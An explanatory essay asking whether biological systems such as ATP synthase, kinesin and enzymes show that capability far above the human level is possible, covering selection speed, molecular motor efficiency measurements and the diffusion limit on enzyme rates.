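# Whether biology and physics show that capability far above the human level is possible

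## The argument from nature and what it has to show

The argument from nature estimates what technology could one day do from what living things already do. Cells contain rotating motors, chemical catalysts and machinery that copies the whole cell, and engineers cannot yet match most of it. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often argue from such examples that capability far above the human level must be possible, since evolution produced them without any intelligence. Some critics hold that evolution has already come close to the limits of physics, which would leave little to improve. Others doubt that the efficiency of a molecular motor has any bearing on intelligence.

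Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection, a search without foresight, produced some system X.
2. X outperforms anything human engineers can build, or it comes near a physical limit.
3. A better search, or better materials, would go further than X.
4. So capability far above the human level is possible.

"Search" here means any process that goes through designs and keeps the better ones, whether natural selection, engineering or machine learning. Steps 1 and 2 provide an existence proof, which shows that something is possible by pointing to an instance of it. An existence proof gives only a lower bound, a level that is certainly achievable, and doesn't establish how much higher one could go. Any claim about levels above X therefore depends on step 3, which requires headroom, the distance between what exists and what physics allows on a stated measure.

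Neither half of step 2 therefore supports step 3. If X already works within a few per cent of a physical limit, no search or material can do much better on that measure, so step 3 fails there. If X merely beats human engineers, step 3 may be true, but X gives no evidence for it.

"Human level" is also ambiguous. It can mean what human minds can do or what human engineers can build. No one can multiply two million-digit numbers in a second unaided, but engineers have long built machines that can. ATP synthase, the rotary motor that makes the cell's fuel, is above the human level only in the engineering sense. An argument from ATP synthase to superhuman minds therefore switches meanings, and it needs the extra premise that evolution, which left room for improvement in molecules, also left room for improvement in brains.

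People draw three conclusions of increasing strength: that capability far above the human level is physically possible, that someone can build it, and that it will come soon. Each can be true without the next. People could always see from birds that flight was possible, but inventors still failed at it for centuries.

### A forecast of this kind that held up

In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, the printed version of a December 1959 lecture, Richard Feynman (1960) asked how small a space could hold every book in the world. He counted 24 million volumes and estimated that they contain 10¹⁵ bits, or yes-or-no choices. He cautiously allowed a cube of 5 × 5 × 5 atoms for each bit, which he rounded to 100 atoms. The total, 10¹⁷ atoms, would fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide, about the size of the smallest speck of dust the eye can see. The allowance of 100 atoms was reasonable,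 because the DNA in every living cell already stores a bit in about 50.

Feynman spoke only of "what is possible in principle", not of how to build such a store. His estimate has held up on those terms, and engineers have made much of the progress needed to reach it. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that today's two-terabyte memory cards each hold 17.6 trillion bits, a fifty-seventh of Feynman's total, and that the gates of the best commercial transistors are less than a hundred atoms across.

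Feynman's forecast was less accurate about timing. He imagined telling the Caltech librarian that "ten years from now" all 120,000 volumes in the library would fit on one library card. At the lecture's estimate of about 4 × 10⁷ bits a volume, the library comes to about 5 × 10¹² bits. A modern memory card can hold three times that much, but engineers took decades to make one. This is also a single forecast that people remember because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how often such forecasts come true.

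### Energy, bits and the Landauer limit

Comparisons between living and engineered machines are mostly about energy. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work at a given temperature. Thermodynamic efficiency is the work obtained divided by the free energy used, so it cannot exceed 100 per cent. Cells carry free energy in ATP, a small molecule whose breakdown powers most of what they do.

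Computing that erases information requires a minimum amount of energy. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, and the disorder removed from the memory must pass to the surroundings as heat. The minimum heat per bit, called the Landauer limit, is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that erase information. Copying a value into a memory cell overwrites whatever the cell held before, but swapping the contents of two cells destroys nothing. Reversible computing replaces copying and erasing with operations like the swap, and so avoids the minimum energy use per operation that the limit imposes. However, it requires a much larger circuit, which has to keep its leftover outputs indefinitely.

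### Biology as a floor, or biology as nearly the best there is

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that biology sets a minimum for what is possible. Algae, for example, are solar-powered factories a micron wide that copy themselves in less than a day, so machines of that kind are possible. They call biology "a conservative bound on what's possible" because natural selection is slow, explores only designs close to existing ones, and has great trouble with improvements that need several changes at once. Their argument allows for some evolved parts being very good. In 2021, Yudkowsky granted that ATP synthase may be close to 100 per cent efficient, which he explained by its age (over 1.5 billion years) and its position as a bottleneck for all metabolism. On this view, the room for improvement should be small in ancient, vital parts and large in recent, complicated ones such as the brain.

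Jacob Cannell, who writes on neuroscience and deep learning, starts from the opposite presumption, that evolution "reliably finds pareto optimal designs", such as the cell, the eye and the brain. A design is Pareto-optimal when nobody can improve it on one measure without making it worse on another. Cannell made this claim in a comment that became the starting point of Noosphere89 (2022), *Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?*, and added in the discussion that anyone who thinks they have found a flaw in an evolved design is probably wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the vertebrate retina badly designed because its wiring is in front of the light-sensitive cells, but Cannell considers it a good design. Cannell (2023) applied this view to technology in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, arguing that cells already work at the thermodynamic limit, so no superintelligence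 will ever build self-copying molecular machines that use energy significantly more efficiently.

A Pareto-optimal cell can still be far from the physical limit on any single measure if improving that measure would worsen another, and an engineer may accept a tradeoff that would kill an organism. A machine can also do more work at the same thermodynamic efficiency by using more energy. A reader of Cannell's essay suggested, for example, that a superintelligence could simply build a brain the size of a factory. Cannell does not deny that machines will overtake people, and expects them to take most of the better-paid intellectual work. The dispute is over how much capability per unit of energy can still improve, which is a narrower question than the essays' titles suggest.

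Steven Byrnes, answering Noosphere89, pointed to invasive species as evidence against the idea that evolution has filled the world with the best possible designs. If a newcomer can thrive where it never evolved, there were probably ways of living there that no local species had taken up.

### How natural selection searches

Errors in copying DNA produce slightly altered organisms, and the alterations that lead to more offspring become more common. Every design is therefore a modified version of an earlier one. Except by luck, a change spreads only if it is useful when it appears, however useful it might be later. If five genes help only in combination, and a tenth of the population carries each, then one organism in 100,000 has all five, and the combination almost never gets a chance to spread.

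The standard illustration is the giraffe's laryngeal nerve, which connects the brain to the voice box. It runs down the whole neck, loops around the aorta near the heart and climbs back up. In fish the corresponding nerve took a direct route from the brain to the gills. As necks grew, the loop grew with them, and Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that the nerve is now fifteen feet long, with a signal delay ten to twenty times longer than necessary. A shorter route would require several simultaneous changes, each useless without the others. The example is good evidence that selection can get stuck with a poor design, but weaker evidence that large gains remain unused, because the delay must have killed few giraffes and selection has little power to remove a defect that does little harm.

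Selection is also slow, and here one can calculate. Let a mutation give its carriers a fitness advantage s, so that they have 1 + s times as many offspring as the others. Each generation the ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a factor of 1 + s. In a population of N that ratio starts at about 1 to N and ends at about N to 1, so it has to grow by a factor of N². For small s this takes

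2 ln(N) / s generations,

which is also the expression that Stephan and Laurent (2026) use in *Interference of Competing Beneficial Mutations on Recombining Chromosomes*. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, worked it out for an advantage of 3 per cent, which is large for a mutation, and a population of 100,000. The answer is 768 generations.

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* repeats this number and adds that the same mutation would need 2,763 generations in a population of a million. The second figure is a mistake, because in the 2007 essay it applies to an advantage of 1 per cent, a change the retelling omits. At 3 per cent, the formula gives 2 × 13.8 / 0.03, or 921 generations. The waiting time depends on population size only through its logarithm, so ten times as many organisms add only a fifth to it. The argument still holds with the corrected figure,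 though evolution looks somewhat faster.

Most such mutations never spread. The chance that a new one takes over is about 2s, here 6 per cent; the fuller formula in *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations*, 1 − e⁻²ˢ, gives 5.8 per cent. The textbook chapter *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* (2022) multiplies 2s by Nₑ/N, where N is the number of individuals and Nₑ, the effective population size, measures how strongly chance acts on the population. Nₑ is almost always smaller than N, so the chance is almost always lower than these figures.

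These are averages from an idealised model. *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation* (Charlesworth, 2020) reports that actual times vary widely around the mean even in very large populations, and Stephan and Laurent show that two beneficial mutations close together on a chromosome can slow each other's spread. Many mutations usually spread at once, however, so the delay of 768 generations for one mutation doesn't measure the pace of evolution as a whole. The textbook chapter describes laboratory populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in which many mutations were spreading at any time. Their fitness rose by 30 per cent on average over 60,000 generations, at a steadily slowing rate.

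More important for the cases in dispute, the same chapter also notes that chance outweighs selection when an advantage is much smaller than 1/Nₑ, where Nₑ is the effective population size. Nₑ runs from about 10⁴ to 10⁹, so the most numerous microbes can keep advantages as small as one part in a hundred million, while a species at the low end loses anything much smaller than one part in ten thousand. We should therefore expect the parts of bacteria to be closer to their limits than features found only in large animals.

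### When an evolved design leaves room

Theory does not tell us in general how near to optimal living things should be. The textbook chapter calls it an "extreme view" that selection always finds the best solution, but allows that selection often brings traits near a peak. Biophysicists have collected many systems that perform close to physical limits. The usual objection was that such performance would require implausibly fine tuning. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) argues that many properties of a system can vary a great deal while performance hardly changes, so a blind search does not have to hit a small target.

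*Invariant non-equilibrium dynamics of transcriptional regulation optimize information flow* (2025), a study of how cells switch genes on and off, is more cautious. It found that information flow trades off against other goals, and it suggests that the last small gains are too slight for selection, so evolution may stop at "good enough". *Optimization principles, revisited* (2026) cites the counting of single photons in vision as a case where doing better would be very hard, but concedes that it is unclear what evolutionary theory predicts about optimality. It also insists that anyone who claims organisms maximise a quantity must first say what stops that quantity from being arbitrarily large. Neither Cannell's presumption nor Yudkowsky's removes the need to identify that limit.

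In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg (2008) offer a test for sorting the cases. They developed it for human enhancement, but it also applies to machines. They ask why evolution has not already made a change if it would be an improvement, and they accept three kinds of answer.

- **Changed trade-offs.** The organism evolved under conditions that no longer hold. Fever raises the human metabolic rate by 13 per cent per degree, which was a serious expense when food was scarce and is a minor one now.
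- **Value discordance.** Evolution favoured whatever left more descendants, and people may want something else. Anxiety and jealousy may have helped our ancestors to reproduce without making anyone's life better.
- **Evolutionary restrictions.** The improvement was out of evolution's reach. Proteins working in water may be unable to make a material at all, as with diamond tooth enamel. Or every small step may lead downhill: a smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so selection cannot shrink the organ away even if having none would be best. Or there has been too little time. An advantage of 0.1 per cent needs 9,200 generations to go from one carrier in 10,000 to half the population, about 230,000 years for humans.

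Where none of these answers fits, Bostrom and Sandberg advise suspecting a hidden drawback. They also advise using the last answer sparingly, because evolution has often done with primitive means what engineers cannot do with advanced ones. An updated version, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), adds that it becomes more reasonable to assume we can outdo evolution as technology advances.

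Only the restrictions bear directly on step 3 of the argument from nature. Changed trade-offs and different values explain how an engineer can outperform evolution without being the better designer. For example, a tractor outpulls an ox partly because nobody needs it to graze or have calves. An engineer has few opportunities of any of these kinds to improve on ATP synthase. Its task has not changed, an engineer would judge it by much the same measure that matters to the cell, and selection has had well over a billion years to work on it. If evolution has brought anything to a physical limit, this motor is a good candidate.

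## How efficient ATP synthase and kinesin are

ATP synthase is a protein complex about ten nanometres across that makes most of the ATP in almost every cell. *Single molecule thermodynamics of ATP synthesis by F1-ATPase* (Toyabe and Muneyuki, 2012) gives the share as about 95 per cent. The complex consists of two motors on one shaft. Fo sits in a membrane and runs on a flow of protons, while F1 projects from the membrane and contains the sites where ATP forms. Fo is normally stronger and turns F1 in the direction that makes ATP. If the proton flow weakens, F1 can break down ATP instead, turning the shaft the other way and making Fo pump protons back. Most measurements concern F1 alone, which researchers call F1-ATPase because it breaks down ATP when it is on its own.

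### From protons to ATP

Cells keep protons more concentrated on one side of the membrane, so the protons tend to flow back. Frasch, Bukhari and Yanagisawa (2022), in *F1FO ATP synthase molecular motor mechanisms*, describe how the bacterium *E. coli* uses this flow:

1. A proton enters a channel that leads partway through the membrane and binds to one unit of a ring of ten identical proteins.
2. The ring turns by 36 degrees, which brings the next unit to the channel. The transfer of protons accounts for 11 of these degrees, and the attraction between a negative charge on the ring and a positive charge on the fixed part accounts for the other 25.
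3. The proton travels round with the ring and leaves through a second channel on the far side.
4. The ring turns the shaft, which is lopsided and so presses differently on each of the three catalytic sites around it.
5. Each site changes shape as the shaft passes. It takes up ADP and phosphate (the two pieces of ATP), then holds them so tightly that they join with almost no further energy, then opens and releases the ATP.

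The three sites go through the same steps a third of a turn apart, so a full turn yields three ATP. Most of the shaft's work goes into weakening a site's hold on newly made ATP, as the biochemist Paul Boyer proposed.

In *E. coli*, ATP synthase uses ten protons to make three ATP. Making one ATP takes about 80 piconewton-nanometres (pN·nm), or 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Each proton must therefore supply at least 24 pN·nm, which corresponds to about 150 millivolts across the membrane. Other species have rings of other sizes, and a larger ring works at a lower voltage but uses more protons per ATP.

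### Measuring a single motor

Rotation was only a well-supported hypothesis until 1997, when Hiroyuki Noji and colleagues filmed it. They fixed F1 to a glass slide and attached a fluorescent protein filament to its shaft. *Thermodynamics and kinetics of the FoF1-ATPase* gives the filament's length as 2.6 micrometres, which is about 260 times the width of the motor. When the team supplied ATP, the filament turned in steps of 120 degrees, always in the same direction. Boyer shared in that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry, as did John Walker, who had worked out the structure of F1.

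Such films also reveal the motor's torque. At this scale inertia is negligible, so drag from the water balances the torque at every moment, and the torque equals the drag coefficient times the speed of rotation. *Catalytic robustness and torque generation of the F1-ATPase* reports that repeated measurements gave about 40 pN·nm. The true value may be somewhat higher, since liquid is more viscous near a glass surface. Work is torque times angle, and a third of a turn is 2π/3 radians, so one ATP yields

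40 × 2π/3 ≈ 84 pN·nm.

Noji and Ueno (2022), in *How Does F1-ATPase Generate Torque?*, round this to 80 pN·nm and describe it as nearly equal to the free energy of one ATP. They attribute much of the torque to a site that binds ATP 235 times more strongly as the shaft turns through 60 degrees. That change corresponds to a free energy of kT ln 235, or 22 pN·nm. Spread over 60 degrees, it gives a torque of 21 pN·nm, about half the total torque. Published values for this step range from about 21 to 54 pN·nm.

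The comparison with ATP is less exact than it looks, because the free energy of ATP depends on the solution:

Δμ = Δμ° + kT ln([ATP] / [ADP][Pi]),

where Δμ° is a constant and the brackets stand for the concentrations of ATP, ADP and phosphate. By the figures in Kulish, Wright and Terentjev (2016), *F1 rotary motor of ATP synthase is driven by the torsionally-asymmetric drive shaft*, a hundredfold change in ADP moves the value from 78 to 97 pN·nm. An output of 80 could therefore mean an efficiency of 82 per cent or of 100. Anyone who wants to tell these apart has to measure the work and calculate the free energy for the same solution.

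### Where "nearly 100%" comes from

In *Nonequilibrium energetics of a single F1-ATPase molecule*, Toyabe, Okamoto and colleagues (2010) attached a pair of plastic beads, 0.29 micrometres across, to the shaft of a single F1 and placed it between four electrodes. An electric field rotating ten million times a second exerted a steady torque on the beads, and the experimenters could make this torque oppose the motor. They could calculate the work done against the torque, but they also needed to know how much heat the beads gave off to the water.

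For that they used an equation that Takahiro Harada and Shin-ichi Sasa had recently derived. A bead in water jitters, and at equilibrium the size of the jitter has a fixed relation to how readily the bead yields to a small push. A motor that drives the bead upsets this relation, and the size of the mismatch reveals the heat:

J = Γv² + Γ ∫ [C(f) − 2kT R′(f)] df.

Here J is the heat per second, Γ the drag coefficient and v the average speed. C(f) is the strength of the jitter at frequency f, and R′(f) measures the response to a small push at that frequency. In every solution Toyabe and colleagues tried, the work and heat from each third of a turn added up to about the free energy of one ATP, which was 72 to 78 pN·nm in most of the experiments. They concluded that F1 works at "nearly 100%" efficiency.

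Their figure counts heat as output. In one experiment, an opposing torque of 17.7 pN·nm slowed the motor from 5.08 to 2.58 turns a second. The work per ATP was 17.7 × 2π/3, or 37 pN·nm, about half of the free energy supplied. The other half warmed the water around the beads. By the usual definition, which counts only work, the motor was about 50 per cent efficient. With no opposing torque, its efficiency by that definition would have been 0 per cent at any speed.

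Toyabe and colleagues counted the heat because it began as work done by the shaft. The shaft pulls the beads through a springy link, so its work first stretches the link and becomes heat only as the beads catch up. A better-matched machine in place of the beads could have used that energy. On this reading, the 100 per cent is the share of ATP's energy that F1 delivers to its shaft, and almost nothing is lost inside the motor.

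Kulish and colleagues reject the claim. They say that work against drag isn't useful work, and that any correct experiment would give 100 per cent, since all the energy of ATP ends up as heat. They are right on the first point but wrong on the second. The equation includes only heat that leaves through the rotation of the beads, so any energy lost inside the motor would be missing from the total. When Toyabe and Muneyuki tested a mutant F1 with changes near its catalytic sites, the total fell clearly short of 100 per cent. Kulish and colleagues' own estimate depends on what counts as output. It is very low for mechanical work, but for protons pumped against a potential of 100 millivolts it is about 16 kT of the roughly 20 that one ATP supplies.

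In the cell, F1 mainly makes ATP, so in the 2012 study Toyabe and Muneyuki ran the motor in reverse, applying enough torque to turn the shaft in the ATP-making direction. They subtracted the heat given off by the beads to find the work that reached F1. Across 19 molecules, the work per third of a turn matched the free energy needed to make one ATP, the minimum thermodynamics allows, even at about 50 turns a second. But they assumed that each third of a turn made one ATP and did not count the ATP produced. An earlier experiment, which used magnets to turn the shaft 10 times a second, had produced less than one ATP per third of a turn. If the shaft sometimes slips past a site without making ATP, the real efficiency is lower.

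### What speed costs

By the strict definition, F1 also reaches 100 per cent efficiency, but only at stall, when the opposing torque is just strong enough to stop it. The work per ATP would then equal the free energy, but the motor doesn't turn on average, so it delivers no power.

If a motor's speed falls linearly as the load rises, its speed is proportional to Δμ − w, where Δμ is the free energy from each ATP and w is the work done per ATP. Its power is then proportional to w(Δμ − w), which is greatest when w is half of Δμ, at 50 per cent efficiency. The loaded motor in the 2010 experiment fits this linear relation well. Its load took up about half of the free energy, and it ran at 51 per cent of its unloaded speed.

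The 50 per cent rule holds only for weakly driven motors. One ATP supplies a free energy Δμ of about 20 kT, which is large enough that the efficiency at maximum power depends on how the load affects the motor's steps. Brown and Sivak (2019), in *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines*, review a simple model in which a load that takes work w per step can either make forward steps rarer or make backward steps more frequent. If it only makes forward steps rarer, the rates of forward and backward steps are proportional to exp((Δμ − w)/kT) and 1, and power peaks when w is about 1 kT, at 5 per cent efficiency. If it only makes backward steps more frequent, the rates are proportional to exp(Δμ/kT) and exp(w/kT). Power then peaks when w is about 17 kT, at 86 per cent efficiency, and the motor runs at 94 per cent of its unloaded speed. So a well-designed molecular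 motor can be fast and efficient, though not perfectly efficient.

F1's efficiency at working speed is less certain. Kasper and Sivak (2020), in *Modeling work-speed-accuracy trade-offs in a stochastic rotary machine*, cite a 2018 measurement by Frasch's group that found an efficiency of at most 72 per cent without a significant opposing force. They also note that most of the experiments showing near-perfect efficiency ran at 0.1 to 10 turns a second, while ATP synthase in living cells is thought to make hundreds. In their simulation, nearly every turn of the shaft drives its three reactions at the slowest speeds, but fewer than one in five does at 100 turns a second.

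That result probably reflects the experiments more than it reflects cells. Kasper and Sivak set the time scale of their model from the drag on a large bead, which corresponds to a diffusion coefficient of about 30 rad²/s. Kulish and colleagues cite a value of about 20,000 rad²/s for the ring that turns the shaft in a real membrane. Time enters the model's equation only in combination with this coefficient, so using the ring's value would move the drop to several thousand turns a second. The model leaves out any limit from the chemical steps, which may come at a lower speed.

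Brown and Sivak put the efficiency of the whole enzyme at work at about 90 per cent in animal mitochondria and 65 per cent in chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis. These figures matter most for the argument from nature because they show that a search without foresight can bring a complicated machine close to a physical limit. They also show that little is left to gain, since no redesign could get more than 1.11 times as much ATP from the same energy in mitochondria, or 1.54 times as much in chloroplasts. On this measure, step 3 of the argument, that a better search would go further, nearly fails for the animal enzyme.

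### Kinesin loses most of its energy

Kinesin is a motor protein that carries cargo through the cell along stiff protein tracks called microtubules. Its two heads step past each other like feet, and it moves 8 nanometres for each ATP it breaks down. *Theoretical Perspectives on Biological Machines* (Mugnai, Hyeon and colleagues, 2019) reports that kinesin has a top speed of about 800 nanometres, or 100 steps, a second and can pull against a force of about 7 piconewtons.

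At that force, one step does 7 × 8 = 56 pN·nm of work, or 66 per cent of the roughly 85 pN·nm that one ATP supplies in a cell. That percentage is misleading as a measure of efficiency because kinesin at stall uses ATP without making any net progress. It appears to use another ATP for each backward step, whereas F1 can make ATP when something forces it backwards.

Ariga, Tomishige and Mizuno (2018), in *Nonequilibrium Energetics of Molecular Motor Kinesin*, therefore measured kinesin while it walked. They attached a half-micrometre bead and used a focused laser to pull back on it with a constant force of 2 piconewtons. The motor did 16 pN·nm of work per step, or 19 per cent of the energy from ATP. Heat released through the bead, calculated with the same equation that Toyabe and colleagues had used, accounted for only about another 1 per cent. The remaining 80 per cent was lost inside the motor.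 Neither backward steps, which were rare at this force, nor the flexible link to the bead could account for the loss, and its exact cause is still unknown.

Other estimates of kinesin's efficiency run from 12 to 90 per cent. Kato, Ariga and Tanogami compared them within a single model and showed that much of the spread comes from different definitions of efficiency (*Energy Conversion, Fluctuation Suppression, and Information Transfer in the Thermodynamic Performance of Kinesin*, 2026). Two of the earlier estimates come from a group led by Hwang, and the highest comes from Leighton and Sivak.

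| Estimate | What counts as output | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| From the stall force | Work of one step at the greatest force | 66% |
| Ariga and colleagues | Work against 2 piconewtons, plus heat from the bead | about 20% |
| Hwang's group | Work under cell conditions | 12% |
| Hwang's group | Steadiness of movement for the energy spent | 28% |
| Leighton and Sivak | Energy and information passed from motor to cargo | 70–90% |
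| Kato and colleagues | Work at the most favourable force | 26% in the laboratory, 18% in cell-like conditions |

Different definitions of efficiency don't fully explain why the estimates differ. When Kato and colleagues applied Leighton and Sivak's measure to their own model, they got 24 per cent for an unloaded motor in cell-like conditions. They attributed most of the difference from Leighton and Sivak's estimate to the inputs. Leighton and Sivak had assumed a low energy for ATP and a high speed, which came from measurements of cargo that several motors may have been pulling at once. Kato and colleagues' cell-like conditions were also crude, because they changed only the drag on the cargo. By the ordinary measure of work, though, all the estimates for a moving motor are low.

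### Whether age explains the difference

Yudkowsky argues that ATP synthase is efficient because it is ancient and vital. If so, younger or less important systems should be less efficient. But age alone can't explain why kinesin loses 80 per cent of its energy internally while ATP synthase loses almost none, because kinesin has also had ample time to improve. Animals, plants and fungi all have kinesins, so their common ancestor probably did too, more than a billion years ago. ATP synthase is older still, since bacteria have it.

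Weaker selection on kinesin is a better explanation for its lower efficiency, because nearly all of a cell's energy passes through ATP synthase and only a small part through kinesin. But this explanation is also insufficient, unless kinesin's share of the energy is far below 1 per cent or saving energy adds very little to the number of offspring. If kinesins use 1 per cent of a cell's ATP, a version that needed half as much would save 0.5 per cent. If that raised the number of offspring by the same proportion, selection could favour it even in species with the smallest effective populations, around 10,000.

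The two motors also have different tasks. ATP synthase converts one store of energy into another, so any energy it wastes is energy it can't store in ATP. Kinesin carries cargo, and the energy it loses helps to keep it moving forwards. Moving the cargo can also take very little work. In water, pulling Ariga and colleagues' bead at 800 nanometres a second takes about 0.2 pN·nm a step, one four-hundredth of what one ATP supplies, but kinesin can't use less than one ATP at a time. Kato and colleagues put the drag in a crowded cell about 300 times higher, so the same speed there would take about 64 pN·nm a step. A motor that must sometimes pull that hard will waste most of its fuel when the load is light. Ariga and colleagues suggest another difference, that F1 runs in reverse and kinesin doesn't. Models that assume such reversibility do reproduce F1's small losses.

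Even for ATP synthase, selection may not have favoured efficiency alone. *Modulation of the H+/ATP coupling ratio by ADP and ATP* questions the assumption that the enzyme evolved only towards the tightest possible coupling. It notes that mitochondria let protons leak back in regulated ways, partly to produce heat, and that the number of protons used per ATP seems to vary with conditions in whole bacteria. Yudkowsky's explanation fits ATP synthase, the motor it was made for, but kinesin gives little support for treating it as a general rule or extending it to the brain.

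Kinesin leaves room for improvement. At a load of 2 piconewtons, a motor without internal losses could do about five times as much work per ATP as kinesin does, and F1, another protein motor, comes close to having no such losses. Nobody knows whether a kinesin that efficient would still be fast and reliable.

### Artificial motors

Artificial molecular motors are slower than kinesin. One of the fastest is a gold particle covered in DNA, which Takanori Harashima, Akihiro Otomo and Ryota Iino described in *Nature Communications* in 2025. The particle rolls across a surface coated with RNA while an enzyme cuts the strands behind it, destroying the track. It covers about 30 nanometres a second, a twenty-seventh of kinesin's top speed, in runs of about 3 micrometres. With more of the enzyme, an earlier version reached about 100 nanometres a second, but its runs became shorter and its direction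 less consistent.

Engineers can also modify the natural enzyme. *Engineering of ATP synthase for enhancement of proton-to-ATP ratio* describes an attempt to make ATP synthase use more protons for each ATP. This should let the enzyme make ATP from a proton gradient too weak for the natural version, though it doesn't raise the enzyme's efficiency.

Human engineers have already matched the efficiency of ATP synthase in larger motors. Big industrial electric motors turn more than 95 per cent of the energy they receive into work. But engineers can't yet build a motor that is as efficient as ATP synthase and only ten nanometres wide.

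## How close enzymes come to the fastest possible rate

ATP synthase and kinesin are also enzymes, proteins that speed up a chemical reaction and come out of it unchanged. An enzyme changes how soon a reaction reaches its end point but not where that end point is, so the natural measure for most enzymes is speed. Speed has a physical limit too. Biochemists have measured thousands of enzymes, so the typical one can be compared with the best.

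### kcat, KM and the diffusion limit

The molecule that an enzyme acts on is its substrate. It enters a pocket in the enzyme, the active site, and leaves as product. When substrate is so plentiful that the active site is never empty, each enzyme molecule works at its top rate, kcat. KM is the concentration of substrate at which the enzyme runs at half that rate, so a low KM means that it copes well with scarcity. At a substrate concentration [S], each enzyme molecule carries out

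kcat [S] / (KM + [S])

reactions a second. Take an enzyme with a kcat of 100 per second and a KM of 1 millimolar (a thousandth of a mole per litre). At 1 millimolar it carries out 50 reactions a second, and at 1 micromolar only about 0.1. When substrate is this scarce, the formula reduces to (kcat/KM) × [S]. The ratio kcat/KM, here 10⁵ per molar per second, is what biochemists call catalytic efficiency. It has nothing to do with thermodynamic efficiency.

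This ratio has a ceiling. Suppose that substrate binds at a rate k₁[S], and that a bound molecule either escapes unchanged at a rate k₋₁ or reacts at the rate kcat. KM is then (k₋₁ + kcat)/k₁, as *Optimization of enzyme parameters for fermentative production of biorenewable fuels and chemicals* sets out, and so

kcat/KM = k₁ × kcat/(k₋₁ + kcat).

The last fraction is the chance that a bound molecule reacts before it escapes. It cannot be more than 1, so kcat/KM cannot be more than k₁, and substrate cannot bind faster than random motion brings it to the active site. Two spheres of equal size in water meet at a rate of about 7 × 10⁹ per molar per second, but a substrate molecule must hit the active site, which is only a small part of the enzyme. The usual figure for the diffusion limit is therefore 10⁸ to 10⁹ per molar per second, though the review *How far can you go?* cites a claim of 10¹⁰.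 At 1 micromolar, between 100 and 1,000 substrate molecules could reach the active site each second, and the enzyme in the example converts at most one in a thousand of them.

The diffusion limit doesn't apply to kcat, which describes what happens once the substrate has arrived, so an enzyme at the limit could still become faster where substrate is abundant.

### Enzymes at the limit

The standard example of an enzyme at the limit is triose phosphate isomerase, which converts one three-carbon sugar into another during the breakdown of glucose. According to *Uniform binding and negative catalysis at the origin of enzymes*, a 1976 article by John Albery and Jeremy Knowles compared the enzyme with a simple chemical catalyst such as acetate and introduced the idea of catalytic perfection, which an enzyme reaches when its kcat/KM matches the diffusion rate.

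*Neutron structures of Leishmania mexicana triosephosphate isomerase in complex with reaction-intermediate mimics* gives a kcat/KM of 8.9 × 10⁶ for the yeast enzyme and describes it as close to the limit, although that figure is at least ten times too low. It is low because it counts all the substrate, about 96 per cent of which has combined with water into a form the enzyme can't use. Counting only the usable 4 per cent raises the figure to about 2 × 10⁸. In *Triosephosphate isomerase catalysis is diffusion controlled* (1988), Blacklow, Raines and colleagues in Knowles's group tested whether the rate is limited by how fast the substrate reaches the enzyme. When they made the solution more viscous, the reaction slowed in proportion, while a sluggish mutant of the enzyme, which was not limited by the substrate's arrival, did not slow.

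The enzyme probably approached perfection as long as two billion years ago. *The Role of Protein Side Chains in Enzyme-Activating Conformational Changes* infers this from the enzyme's active site, which is nearly the same in all the organisms that biochemists have compared, though only about 14 per cent of the whole sequence is. A few other enzymes are in the same range, including acetylcholinesterase, which clears away a signalling molecule between nerve and muscle. A better search could not much improve these enzymes or ATP synthase on the measure in question.

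How much an enzyme speeds up a reaction also depends on how slow the reaction is without it. Richard Wolfenden measured these slow rates, usually by heating the chemicals until they reacted and extrapolating down to room temperature. In *A Proficient Enzyme*, Radzicka and Wolfenden (1995) studied a reaction that cells need to make the building blocks of RNA. Without an enzyme, half of the starting material would take 78 million years to react. Each molecule of the enzyme, OMP decarboxylase, carries out the reaction 39 times a second, which is about 10¹⁷ times faster. Reported speed-ups range from 10⁶ to 10¹⁸, according to *Capturing the free energy of transition state stabilization*. Triose phosphate isomerase, the "perfect" enzyme, is only about 10⁹ times faster than simple base catalysis, because its reaction is much easier.

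### The average enzyme

Textbooks tend to use remarkable enzymes as examples. Bar-Even, Noor and colleagues (2011) instead collected published values of kcat and KM for several thousand enzymes in *The Moderately Efficient Enzyme*. The median kcat was about 10 per second. The median kcat/KM was about 10⁵ per molar per second, 1,000 to 10,000 times below the diffusion limit.

They attributed much of this to weak selection. Enzymes of central metabolism, which handle most of a cell's carbon and energy, were on average about 30 times faster than those of secondary metabolism, which make compounds such as pigments and poisons. *Improving the phenotype predictions of a yeast genome-scale metabolic model* found a similar but smaller difference in yeast. The median kcat was 120 per second for enzymes of carbohydrate and energy metabolism, compared with 71 per second for all 764 enzymes in the model.

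Selection for speed weakens as an enzyme gets faster. Enzymes work in chains, and the flow through a chain depends on every enzyme in it. If one enzyme accounts for 1 per cent of the total resistance to flow, doubling its speed raises the flow by only about 0.5 per cent. Doubling it again adds about half as much, and eventually the gain is so small that chance outweighs selection. *Synthetic biology for the directed evolution of protein biocatalysts* gives essentially this explanation for why most enzymes are slow, and argues that this is what makes them worth improving.

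However, the factor of 1,000 or more overstates what a cell could gain. Many enzymes work at substrate concentrations near or above their KM, where capturing substrate faster would make little difference. Nearly all the measurements also come from test tubes rather than cells. Weak selection is one explanation for the gap, but Bar-Even and colleagues also found signs that small substrates are hard to bind because they give the enzyme little to hold. *Harnessing Generative AI to Decode Enzyme Catalysis and Evolution for Enhanced Engineering* calls the question unresolved and suggests that many enzymes are still improving, because the sequences that generative models rate as more probable tend to belong to more active enzymes.

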